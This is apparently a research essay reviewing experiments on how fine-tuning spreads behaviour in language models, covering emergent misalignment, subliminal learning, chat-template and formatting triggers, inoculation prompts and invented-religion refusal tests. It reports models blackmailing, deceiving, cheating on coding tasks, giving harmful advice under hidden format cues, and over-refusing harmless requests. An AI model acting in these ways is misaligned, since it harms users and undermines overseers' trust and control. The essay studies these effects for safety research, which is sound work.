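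Anthropic got better results on agentic tests. Kutasov and colleagues reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, the text in which Anthropic describes Claude's intended values. Their documents described one character in detail and were followed by chat training, whereas OpenAI's documents described many fictional AIs. The experiments also used different models and tests, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

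Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, come closest to testing how earlier learning affects the spread of good training. They trained models on documents discussing different specifications of a model's values, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. The models generalized to different values depending on which specification the documents discussed. Since the fine-tuning was the same, the difference must have come from the earlier training. This supports the part of the objection about safety training, but it concerns which values spread, not how far they would spread in a model with no relevant concepts.

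### Whether good behaviour has room to spread

Fine-tuning can't make a model much safer on questions it already answers safely. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct advice, it stayed as well behaved as before. Their test was designed to detect misalignment, and the original model showed almost none, so a ceiling effect would have hidden any beneficial spread.

One way to allow for it is to compare an improvement with the largest improvement possible:

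share of room used = (new score − baseline score) ÷ (maximum score − baseline score)

Here are four results for the model that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained on health conversations. The maximum score is 1.

| Test | Baseline | Health-trained | Gain | Share of room used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 0.940 | 0.983 | 0.043 | 72% |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | 0.037 | 23% |
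| Deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | 0.068 | 17% |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | 0.264 | 31% |

The gain on the coding tasks is about six times the gain on questions about goals and values, but less than half of it when each is measured as a share of the room for improvement. These figures are rough, because the tests use different scoring rules and the improvement in general misalignment wasn't statistically significant. But they show that a high baseline can easily make broad improvement look trivial.

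*some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, a student project for a Harvard course on AI safety, tried to avoid the ceiling by choosing subjects on which models still had room to improve. The student fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 good answers about bioethics and tested it on environmental policy. Its alignment score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 out of 100, and its answers became more coherent. However, GPT-4o both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so the model may have learned a style that GPT-4o rates highly. In a second experiment, training the model on its own answers to everyday requests also raised its alignment score, apparently because it followed prompts better. Some of the gain on environmental policy may therefore have little to do with ethics.

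A ceiling can't explain every weak result. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, good and bad documents produced similar scores on most of the chat tests. Scores on nearly all the tests rose during later reinforcement learning, so there had been room for improvement.

Another possible reason for an asymmetry is that bad behaviour is usually more informative about character. Suppose a careful adviser gives harmful advice 1% of the time and a reckless one 50% of the time. One harmful answer makes the odds that the adviser is reckless 50 times higher, while one good answer only about doubles the odds that they are careful. Most people can give correct advice about brake fluid, even if their character is bad. On this account, good training should spread further when it includes difficult cases that a merely competent assistant would get wrong, or reasons that reveal the assistant's values. The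 results from Jagadeesh and colleagues and from Kutasov and colleagues fit this prediction, though neither team set out to test it.

The ceiling also makes it hard to compare familiar tasks with invented ones. A model has no particular reason to refuse help with a lawn until it is taught Gramenism, so 1a3orn's refusals could rise from a very low level to about 60%. Suppose ordinary safety training raises refusals of dangerous requests in a new domain from 95% to 99%. That is a change of only 4 points, but it removes four fifths of the remaining failures. Someone who compared the raw changes would conclude that invented content spreads better, even if existing concepts had made the safety training far more effective.

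*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) addresses part of this problem. Its benchmark measures how much fine-tuning changes each of eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and pairs every harmful dataset with a matched benign control. This separates new behaviour from what the model already did. The benchmark can't detect improvement in behaviour that was already near the top of the scale. Detecting that would require harder questions or a model that starts out behaving worse.

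## Spread that needs no concept

The goblin habit that Zhao and colleagues taught Llama may have spread through the chat template, which all the conversations shared in addition to the assistant persona. A chat template is a fixed pattern of markers that software puts around every message to a chat model to show where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start. Many templates also insert a default system prompt. These tokens are the same whatever the user asks about, so if fine-tuning ties a behaviour to them, the behaviour can appear in every domain without any concept linking the domains. An invented behaviour would then spread too, and a prior-free task wouldn't necessarily understate broad generalization.

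One version of this idea, the 2026 Piggyback Hypothesis, holds that a fine-tuned behaviour can attach to the chat-template prefix and so appear on unrelated topics. Its proponents report that token-regularized training, which is meant to limit this attachment, reduced off-topic spread by 54.3% on average in settings such as abstention (declining to answer), tool use and refusal. This suggests that the template matters a lot in those settings but that something else causes much of the spread. An average over such different behaviours could also hide cases in which the template hardly matters.

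### The template in the calculation

The minimum-weight calculation already allowed for a feature that is present in every conversation. If that feature is the template, with strength t, and the local feature has strength 1, the output in a new domain is:

(s² + t²) ÷ (s² + t² + 1)

With t = 1, this gave 0.50 for an invented behaviour (s = 0) and 0.91 for a familiar one (s = 3). With a stronger template (t = 3), the outputs rise to 0.90 and 0.95. The invented task then understates the spread only slightly, because the template produces most of it.

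The calculation also suggests two ways to separate the routes. One is to test the model without the template. The other is to mix ordinary conversations into the training data, which forces the template's weight to 0 because the template is present in them and the trained behaviour isn't. These are the outputs in a new domain for t = 1:

| Training and test | Invented behaviour (s = 0) | Familiar behaviour (s = 3) |
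|---|---|---|
| Trained alone, tested with the template | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Trained alone, tested without the template | 0 | 0.82 |
| Trained with ordinary conversations, tested with the template | 0 | 0.90 |

The last row assumes that the ordinary conversations don't evoke the shared concept. If they do, and their answers are ordinary, the familiar behaviour will also spread less.

An experiment that trains only on invented content may show a lot of spread that would vanish with a realistic mixture of training data. 1a3orn's Gramenism experiment is less exposed to this problem because its training data included ordinary chatbot answers, so the model couldn't fit the data by refusing whenever it saw the chat format.

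### A preference learned from numbers

Subliminal learning is the clearest case of a behaviour spreading from training data that seems to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated it in 2025. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, such as the cat, and had it continue lists of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on these lists, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), this happens most consistently when teacher and student derive from the same model, though preferences can pass between different models if the teacher's answers cover a broad range of requests.

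Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, examined which part of the prompt the preference comes from. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, and used three system prompts: Qwen's default, which identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud; one that identifies it as ChatGPT, created by OpenAI; and an empty one. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned a wolf after fine-tuning with rank-32 LoRA. Before fine-tuning, the share was 8.9%.

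| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

The preference was strong only when the training and test prompts gave the model the same name. The 19.9% in the top row is probably just the usual rate under the ChatGPT prompt, since the model trained with an empty prompt gave nearly the same figure.

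LoRA fine-tuning trains small added matrices called adapters, which researchers can switch on or off at individual tokens. For cats and eagles, Nief and colleagues recovered most of the preference by switching the adapters on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt. With the adapters on everywhere except that word, very little of the preference remained.

They also tested owls and wolves with an empty system prompt, so that training and test shared only the markers of the chat template. Switching the adapters on only at those markers recovered the preference, and switching them off at the markers removed it. The preference also disappeared when they trained and tested without a chat template. These results are the most direct evidence that the template alone can carry a behaviour from one kind of task to another.

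The effect is fragile, though. It was weak or absent when the LoRA rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared with full fine-tuning. The best rank differed between animals, a preference for dolphins never transferred, and Llama 3.1 showed no subliminal learning.

The number lists may carry some meaning. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found that a model instructed to love lions wrote more numbers of 700 and above, while one instructed to love mice wrote fewer. Across 28 animals, the balance shifted toward large numbers as the animal's weight and top speed increased. A student might in principle pick up the idea of a large, fast animal from such a list.

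That doesn't seem to be how the students learned. Kim and Choi resampled the lists from two teachers, one that preferred ravens and one that preferred snails, so that their average first digits matched. The students still acquired the preferences about as strongly. Most of the effect came from the 12% of tokens where the two teachers' predictions diverged. Training on those tokens alone preserved the effect, and excluding them left only 14% of it. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) added random noise to the weights of both teacher and student, which increased the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They infer that structures in the weights with no particular meaning play a crucial role, which is plausible because random noise is unlikely to make a concept clearer.

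So subliminal learning doesn't need a concept that connects number lists with questions about animals. The result still involves an existing concept, because the student ends up preferring wolves, which it knew about from pretraining.

### Misalignment confined to a format

If a behaviour attaches to whatever the training prompts have in common, giving those prompts a distinctive format should keep the behaviour from appearing in prompts without that format. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by training three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, on harmful advice with no harmless examples. Every training question ended with an instruction to answer inside a pair of start and end tags, and every answer did so. Saxena then asked the models the usual open-ended questions with and without the instruction.

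| Harmful training data | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.0–1.0% | 12.2–22.8% |
| Extreme sports | 1.3–2.5% | 8.8–26.3% |
| Finance | 6.3–16.3% | 21.3–40.0% |

Models trained on the medical data with no instruction about tags gave misaligned answers 9.5 to 23.5% of the time. Adding one formatting instruction to the training questions therefore removed nearly all the misalignment from ordinary conversations, and including the instruction in a conversation brought it back.

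This is a problem for a simple version of either explanation. The tests without the instruction still used the normal chat template, and the models still had their concepts of harm and recklessness, but neither was enough to produce misalignment after the medical training.

The calculation predicts weaker containment than Saxena found. Suppose the instruction is a feature of strength 3, alongside a shared concept of strength 3, a template of strength 1 and a medical feature of strength 1. The output in a new domain would be 0.50 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. Part of the gap between the prediction and the result may come from Saxena's scoring, which counted an answer as misaligned only if its alignment score was below 30 out of 100. A model with a weaker tendency toward harmful advice might rarely score that low, so its misalignment rate could be close to zero even though some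 of the tendency had spread.

Saxena argues that the models responded to the meaning of the instruction. When Qwen saw a reworded request for the same tags, it gave misaligned answers 10 to 11% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the original wording. In another run, every training question asked the model to begin with "it looks like a duck". A request to begin with "it quacks like a duck" later produced more misalignment than the original phrase (23.8% versus 17.5%). These results rule out a trigger that depends on the exact sentence, but the reworded requests shared distinctive words with the originals. A model that reacted only to the tags, or to the word "duck", would behave the same way. Testing a request to say "it honks like a goose" would have helped separate the two explanations.

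In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment stayed contained in a more realistic setting, where developers mix harmful data with harmless data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on a mix of the insecure-code dataset and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 no more than 2.1%. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rates rose to 25.0% and 43.3%.

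The ordinary conversations probably taught the models that the chat template alone isn't a cue for bad behaviour, as in the last row of the calculation's first table. But the calculation left most of the familiar behaviour intact, and here almost none of it remained on ordinary questions. The difference probably arose because the ordinary conversations also showed the assistant helping people who relied on its advice. These examples would have counteracted the general concept as well as the template, leaving the code format as the main cue for misalignment.

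Dubiński and colleagues also retested the educational control, in which the user asks for insecure code for a class. On the standard questions, GPT-4.1 trained on this data was almost never misaligned, in line with the original result. When they put each question inside a message about preparing class materials, the model gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, even though the message included a statement that the answer wouldn't contain intentional errors. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero in both tests, so the message didn't cause misalignment by itself.

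So the benign request in the control may have partly confined the misalignment to similar requests, rather than preventing the model from learning it, which is the usual interpretation. The evidence is mixed, because GPT-4o trained on the same educational data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the class message.

### Fixed prompts as a confounder

An irrelevant sentence that appears in every training prompt, such as a fact about Venus, can also make a learned behaviour weaker in prompts that lack the sentence. Even switching from one bland system prompt to another can weaken the behaviour. Qwen models trained on insecure code under their default system prompt showed less emergent misalignment when tested with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" than when tested with the default one. An experimenter who changed the training prompt in only one of two runs could easily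 mistake this effect for a difference in what the models had learned.

Inoculation prompts are especially prone to the problem. An inoculation prompt is an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training only, so that the model shows the trait less when the instruction is removed. One explanation is that the instruction makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, so training changes the model's character less. But the instruction is also in every training prompt, so removing it makes the test less like training.

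Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the dataset of harmless facts that match Hitler's biography, using the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the system prompt. When tested with no system prompt, most of the resulting models almost never identified as Hitler, compared with 31% of the time for models trained without the inoculation prompt. When tested with the inoculation prompt, the same models did so nearly 100% of the time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced substantial rates in some models. Because this instruction has the opposite meaning, the models must have been responding partly to its wording.

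Researchers can check for this by using many rewordings of the constant prompt across the training data. If a trait then spreads further, the fixed wording had been limiting its spread. However, rewording an inoculation prompt also often brings back some of the unwanted trait, possibly because varied wording makes the inoculation less effective.

Commercial models show similar problems after ordinary training. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers assemble training data from separate batches, each with its own formatting and phrasing, which models then treat as cues. Asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless request to write a function for buying vouchers, calling it dangerous and probably illegal. Murray and colleagues suggest that financial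 vocabulary triggered the refusal.

These cases came from an automated search for failures, so the results don't show how often such failures occur in normal use. But rewording the prompts reduced the failure rates only slightly, which suggests that the failures didn't depend on one exact wording. The failures matter here because refusals are a main product of safety training. A refusal can spread to new subjects through vocabulary they share with the training data, even when nothing harmful is involved. A test that measures only how widely a model refuses would score this as successful spread.

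### Promoted names and unequal lengths

Fine-tuning can also have a crude effect that appears in almost any context. Kim and Choi fine-tuned small Qwen and Llama models on short answers about animals. They taught some models to like an animal, some to dislike it and some merely to mention it. All three kinds of training made the animal's name more likely, and by about the same amount whether the new context was about liking or disliking something. Models given the attitude in a system prompt did distinguish between the two contexts.

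The name also became more likely in places where it made no sense. On average, its first fragment became about 130 times more likely in the middle of a list of numbers and about 15 times more likely after "The capital of France is", though both probabilities were still small. Most of the increase came from activity that was the same at every position in the text, so fine-tuning had added something close to a constant push toward that fragment. For the chub, a kind of fish, the fragment was "ch". The word "fish", which is much closer in meaning, ranked 2,588th among the tokens that training promoted.

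An invented name could presumably spread the same way. A model fine-tuned on sentences about klarbus might bring up klarbus in conversations about tax. An experimenter who counted mentions would report very broad spread, but the mentions wouldn't show that the model had learned any attitude to klarbus. This kind of spread explains little of emergent misalignment, however, since most of the extreme-sports model's misaligned answers had nothing to do with sport.

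A constant push can have richer content than a fragment of a name. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* compared activations on the first few tokens of random web pages before and after a model was fine-tuned, and found that the average difference reflected the training topic even on this text. Adding the difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice made it answer a request for a joke with a pitch for high-growth stocks. The researchers attribute the difference to overfitting on a concept shared by all the training examples. Removing it made the model worse on its fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data mostly prevented the difference from forming.

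So a behaviour can appear everywhere and still depend on the meaning of the training data. An invented dataset with a single constant theme might leave a similar trace, but it is unclear whether the trace would be as strong if the theme were new to the model.

Answer length can also spread across domains without any change of meaning. It accounted for most of the apparently rapid cure in *An Emergent Mirage*, where the harmless financial advice was much longer than the harmful advice. Longer answers contribute more tokens to training, which may be why the difference in length had such a large effect, though the paper doesn't establish this.

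The artefact gives more reason to doubt claims that misalignment can be cured quickly than to doubt the misalignment itself. It is a serious concern for comparisons with prior-free tasks because invented answers are often very short. If one model learns to reply "gorvel" and another learns to write a paragraph of careful advice, a difference in spread could come from answer length alone.

### How much is left for concepts

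Spread can mean that the trained behaviour appears on new prompts, or that a different but related behaviour appears. A shared template can account for the first. If a model learns to mention goblins in response to the marker that opens its reply, it will mention them in every domain. But a model trained to write insecure code recommends a crime when asked how to make money, and something has to connect the two behaviours. The template doesn't explain that connection, because it is equally present in conversations where the model behaves well.

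Subliminal learning shows that such a connection can exist without any obvious meaning, so it is a possible alternative to a persona, but it is probably not the main explanation of emergent misalignment. Subliminal learning works most reliably when the data comes from a copy of the same model, whereas the same three sets of harmful advice caused misalignment in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. It also disappeared with full fine-tuning, while the misalignment from bad medical advice did not. The evidence from insecure code is less clear, because its effect on Qwen2.5-32B almost vanished with full fine-tuning. A fragile shortcut may have produced much of the misalignment in that case.

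Nadaf's experiment is better evidence for the role of concepts. Removing the persona subspace during training eliminated the misalignment even though the chat template stayed in place, so the template alone wasn't enough to produce it, at least in that model.

The two routes may also work together. Nief and colleagues copied activations from a model that had acquired a preference into one that hadn't, and the preference appeared even when they inserted the activations at different tokens. The shared tokens seem to trigger a signal that works at many token positions. For emergent misalignment, that signal could be a persona direction. The assistant persona feature in GPT-4o is most active at the marker that opens the assistant's reply, so part of the template may already evoke a persona. Names also worked much better than other text as the shared part of the prompt. With "Claude" in place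 of "Qwen" in the system prompt, the preference for wolves reached 75.8% at the best rank, while with a prompt of random nonsense it never exceeded 11%. Tokens that the model already associates with a character may therefore be better triggers, in which case even the template route depends partly on pretraining.

Nobody has measured what share of emergent misalignment depends on the template. Researchers could test this by switching off the adapters at the template's markers in a model trained on harmful advice, as Nief and colleagues did for animal preferences. The evidence so far suggests that shared formats and prompts strongly influence where misalignment appears, since a single formatting instruction could reduce it from 22.8% to zero in Qwen. They explain much less about why training on one kind of bad behaviour produces another.

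The objection to prior-free tasks is therefore weakest when they are used to test whether a model will repeat a trained behaviour on new subjects. An invented refusal rule, trained and tested in the same chat format, could spread widely through the format alone, perhaps more widely than it would in a normal mixture of training data. The objection is stronger when the tasks are used to test whether training a model to refuse dangerous requests will also make it more honest, because an arbitrary rule about torvane gives the model no basis for linking refusal to honesty.

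## Experiments that compare invented with familiar content

The direct way to test the objection is to train models on familiar and invented versions of the same material and compare how far the behaviour spreads. The experiment with Gramenism comes closest to this test because it began with a real religion.

### Catholicism and Gramenism

1a3orn first tried to turn a base model into a Catholic chatbot. Just under half of the training examples were ordinary questions with factual answers, and the same number were questions that a Catholic would answer distinctively, such as whether baptism has any effect on your life. The rest were refusals for reasons unrelated to morality, for instance because the question was gibberish or asked for the capital of Venus. 1a3orn read all of the roughly 320 refusals to check that none appealed to right and wrong.

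The test was a list of about 40 requests that a strict Catholic would decline, such as arguing that abortion is good. Another language model classified each reply as an acceptance, a refusal or a deflection. 1a3orn then repeated the procedure with Gramenism, using twice as many examples because the model had to learn the whole religion from them.

| | Catholic | Catholic, without non-moral refusals | Gramenist |
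|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 6,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Ordinary answers | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Answers that express the religion | 45% | 50% | 45% |
| Non-moral refusals | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Refused requests that violate the religion | about 80% | about 17% | about 60% |
| Refused unrelated requests | 8% | no figure | no figure |

The familiar religion produced more refusals from half as much training, but this is only suggestive evidence for the objection because the gap has several other possible explanations. 1a3orn expected Catholicism to be easier, since pretraining text must contain thousands of Catholics declining to do what their church forbids.

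One possible explanation for the difference is chance. If the Gramenist test also had 40 requests, the two models refused 32 and 24 requests, and the usual 95% interval for the difference in refusal rates runs from about 0 to 40 percentage points. That interval assumes that the two lists were equally hard and that a second training run would give the same result.

The Gramenist model also hadn't fully learned its religion. When asked for a single-grain bread recipe, it supplied one and explained that such bread honours "the divine unity of one grain", the opposite of the doctrine. If it had correctly learned three quarters of the relevant doctrines and refused only on those grounds, a 60% refusal rate would mean that it refused 80% of the requests it recognized as forbidden, the same rate as the Catholic model. 1a3orn suspects that a larger model would refuse more often because it would learn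 the doctrines more fully.

There is also no baseline model trained only on the ordinary answers and non-moral refusals. Such a model might already decline some of the Catholic requests, since chatbots in the pretraining data are often cautious about abortion, but it would presumably never decline to help with a lawn. The belief training may therefore have raised refusals at least as much for Gramenism as for Catholicism. However, some of the Gramenist requests asked for reasons why the religion is dumb, and a polite assistant might decline those without knowing any of the religion's doctrines.

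The Catholic model refused only 8% of the control requests, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse everything. At least one of those refusals was reasonable. The model declined to argue against criticisms of Communism, and 1a3orn had forgotten that the Catholic Church has teachings against Communism. Others were mistakes. For example, the model declined to help someone persuade a friend to stop playing online games, on the grounds that this would be manipulative.

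The largest difference in the experiment came from removing the non-moral refusals, not from inventing content. Without them, the Catholic model's refusals fell from about 80% to 17%, and another 17% of its replies deflected or half-answered. When asked for three reasons why abortion is good, this model said it isn't, then listed three reasons anyway. It had the same access to pretraining text about Catholics as the first model and readily stated Catholic views, but it rarely acted on them. 1a3orn suggests that someone who tries to answer every question, however garbled, is abnormally compliant, and that a model imitating such a person is unlikely to show moral scruples. A familiar concept can therefore have little effect on a model's behavior until the training data shows that the relevant kind of act, in this case refusing, is possible.

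The Gramenist beliefs appeared outside their own subject at least once. When the model was asked for three reasons why liberal economics is false, its answer was that liberal economics promotes monoculture, and that a society with a narrow economy collapses as a field with a single crop does. The model applied the doctrine to the question rather than just repeating a trained word. But this took little generalization, because the catechism already condemned monoculture in society as well as in fields. It is also only one answer, which 1a3orn chose partly because it was funny.

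For both religions, the experiment mainly tested whether a model would go from stating a belief to refusing a request about the same subject. It hardly measured generalization to other subjects, which is what the objection is about. Gramenism is also recognizably a religion, so both models could draw on the same general concept of religion.

### Facts that a model half knows

Prior knowledge is easier to measure for facts than for beliefs. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) used the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes do and where in the cell they do it. Each term has an arbitrary identifier, such as GO:0005634 for "nucleus". They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each identifier 50 times, with some randomness in the answers. If at least one answer was right, they counted the model as having latent knowledge of the term, even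 if its most likely answer was wrong.

They fine-tuned the model on 400 terms and tested it on 379 others, all of which it had initially got wrong. Over 20 passes through the training data, 22 of the untrained terms (5.8%) became correct at some point. This almost never happened among the 338 terms for which the model had no latent knowledge. At any given stage of training, a term with latent knowledge was about 14 times as likely to become correct as a term without it, after adjustment for how often the term and its identifier appear in medical papers. This estimate is rough because so few terms became correct, and its 95% interval is 4 to 43.

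Direct training depended much less on what the model already knew. In a companion experiment on 800 terms for symptoms and other clinical features, the model eventually learned 98% of the terms it half knew and 70% of the rest. Together, the two experiments fit the objection's prediction that training can teach unfamiliar content fairly well, but that unfamiliar content gains almost nothing from training on something else.

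However, the task makes this result almost inevitable. Knowing the identifier for "nucleus" doesn't help anyone work out the identifier for "mitochondrion", so a model can get an untrained term right only by luck or because it saw the answer in pretraining. By contrast, someone who has learned why followers of Gramenism avoid uniform lawns can work out what they would think of a uniform hedge. The gene-term results are therefore better evidence about recalling half-forgotten facts than about extending a rule.

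Some of the successes may also have come from random changes in the model's probabilities. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how likely models were to name particular animals while the models trained on data that expressed no preference for any animal. The probabilities still changed, and they changed more for animals that started with a higher probability (correlation 0.87 across 60 cases with number lists). An identifier that the model already considered fairly likely could have reached first place in the same way at one of the 20 checks. The model's answers did change a lot. Of 43 gene terms that it got right before fine-tuning, it got 24 wrong at least once afterwards.

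### Arbitrary labels on familiar groups

In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) took something a model already knew, such as which continent a place is on, and assigned each continent a random animal. They then trained the model on sentences about an imaginary novel in which the emblem of Italy shows a crab. Every other European place in the training data also had a crab, but no sentence mentioned continents. They then asked about places left out of the training data, such as Munich. A model could extend the rule to Munich and answer "crab" only by using its existing knowledge of where Munich is.

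They repeated this with 70 kinds of fact and 11 open models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. All the models reached 100% accuracy on the training items for every kind of fact, so differences in how well the new rule extended to other items can't come from differences in how well the models learned the training examples. This is a large advantage over the comparison of religions.

The best predictor of how well the new rule generalized was how easily a simple classifier could read the original fact from the model's activations before fine-tuning. For continents, the classifier must identify Europe using only weighted sums of the activations on the word "Paris". Mehri and Schütze measured how much better the classifier did on unseen places than always guessing the most common answer. Within each model, this measure had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with generalization. The correlation was still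 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts, how many answers and training items there were, and how often the items appeared in a large collection of pretraining text.

Being able to state the facts was a weaker predictor, with a correlation of 0.63 to 0.74. Mehri and Schütze call a fact "inert" if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a new task. This matters for testing the objection because a model may define dishonesty well and still not represent it in a form that fine-tuning can easily use. Questioning a model about a concept therefore doesn't establish that its training can generalize through that concept.

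The models' mistakes followed the same pattern. If a model gave Munich the zebra that belonged to Asia, the classifier had often ranked Asia among its top answers for Munich. The classifier's top three answers accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers among the items. The original model's three most likely answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

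The experiment suggests that arbitrary content can generalize through existing concepts. Crabs have no connection with Europe, yet the model extended the label to new places when it represented the underlying group clearly. The kind of label made little difference: replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories left the correlation at 0.91 to 0.93 in the one small model that Mehri and Schütze tested this way. In the earlier example of the assistant that won't help anyone "bren a torvane", the obstacle to generalization is that the model can't tell what kind of request this is. If it instead learned to answer "gorvel" to a range of recognizably dangerous requests, it might well give the same answer to other kinds of dangerous requests.

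The evidence is correlational, since nobody made a fact easier or harder to read and then checked whether the new rule generalized differently. The rule also spread only within the group. The model gave Munich a crab because Munich is in Europe, but the experiment didn't test whether learning about crabs changed the model's other behaviour. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, is surprising because training on one behaviour produces different ones.

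### Surprising text and inappropriate spread

The gene terms and the animal labels both suggest that spread depends on what the model already knows. In an experiment at Google DeepMind, described in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found that *less* expected content can spread more. They created Outlandish, a set of 1,320 short texts that each contain one of 12 ordinary words, such as "vermilion", "haggis" or "electrician". The texts range from plain facts to randomly ordered words. One strange passage about hurricanes ends by claiming that people most often associate joy with vermilion.

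They trained a model on one text at a time, mixed in with normal training data, and then gave it unrelated sentences to complete. After the passage about joy, a model suggested vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. Sun and colleagues call this priming and measure it as follows:

priming = average over test sentences of (probability of the word after training ÷ probability before training)

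The probability the model gave to the key word in its original text before training predicted priming better than the other measurements they took before training. The lower this probability, the more the word later appeared where it didn't belong. Words with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to cause priming, while more expected words caused very little. The pattern held in models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families, and in PaLM 2 it was clear after only three widely spaced presentations of a text.

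The relation also held among the 110 texts for a single word. The test sentences for a given word were always the same, so the starting probabilities used as denominators were the same too. Dividing by a small starting probability can make a trivial change look large, but it therefore doesn't explain this result.

Sun and colleagues also tested the relation by changing 48 texts that had caused some of the worst priming. They added sentences that led up to the surprising word more gradually, which made it more probable in context. Priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the Gemma and Llama models, and the models still learned the original text. Choosing the worst cases makes some improvement likely by chance, but this method also did better than two other ways of expanding the texts. The cause remains unclear. Surprising text might spread further because a model has to change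 more to memorize it, but priming rose along with memorization only in PaLM 2, not in Gemma or Llama.

This suggests that prior-free tasks could overstate broad generalization, rather than understate it as the objection claims. An invented word is about as improbable as a word can be, so a model might start using it in many contexts, and an experimenter might mistake this for broad generalization. That is an extrapolation, because all 12 words in Outlandish were real. Existing concepts also limited the priming. "Vermilion" spread mainly to other questions about colour, and much less to questions about countries or jobs.

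The gene-term result is compatible with this because the two experiments measured different things. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi counted correct answers to questions outside the training data, which were more common when the model already had partial knowledge of the answer. Sun and colleagues measured how much a trained word intruded where it was wrong, which was greater when the model had given the word a low probability in the training text.

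A comparison of invented with familiar content could also favour either one, depending on whether the researcher reports ratios or absolute changes in probability. A word that goes from 0.001% to 0.1% has become 100 times more likely but will still almost never appear. Sun and colleagues measured ratios, while *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* measured absolute changes and found larger ones for traits that were already common.

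Traits may behave like the words in Outlandish. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a toy experiment in which every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still wrote in capitals. The paper suggests that inoculation works by making a trait less surprising. If so, this result resembles the effect of introducing "vermilion" gradually, though the instruction's fixed wording may also have contributed.

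### From facts to values

A factual question usually has one right answer, so researchers can separate correct generalization from error. This is harder with values, because the same examples can support several of them. Li and colleagues demonstrated this in work on model spec midtraining, using two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model. They first trained both copies on documents about an assistant that preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents explained these preferences by a belief in affordability, and the other's by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed the preferences.

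The first model preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. In both cases, the value spread more when the model was trained on both the documents and the cheese conversations than on the documents alone. A taste for cream cheese is morally almost arbitrary, yet it helped spread a value once the model had learned a reason for it. It is uncertain how far this result applies to realistic training, because OpenAI found that the effects of documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear once a model had learned to reason, and the cheese experiment did not include that later stage.

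One of the main differences between values and facts like the gene identifiers may be that values come with reasons. Li and colleagues also compared two ways of expanding five safety rules to the same length, by explaining the values behind them or by adding more detailed rules. Both reduced misbehaviour in new scenarios, but the explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which a model reinterpreted its own safety rules to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules. Gene identifiers have no such rationale, so the gene-term study is a poor guide to invented rules that come with reasons.

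Values also tend to change together. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) trained models to express particular values and found more empathy and validation whichever value it trained. This could be because models represent many values as parts of one kind of character, or equally because all the training answers were written in a similar, warm style.

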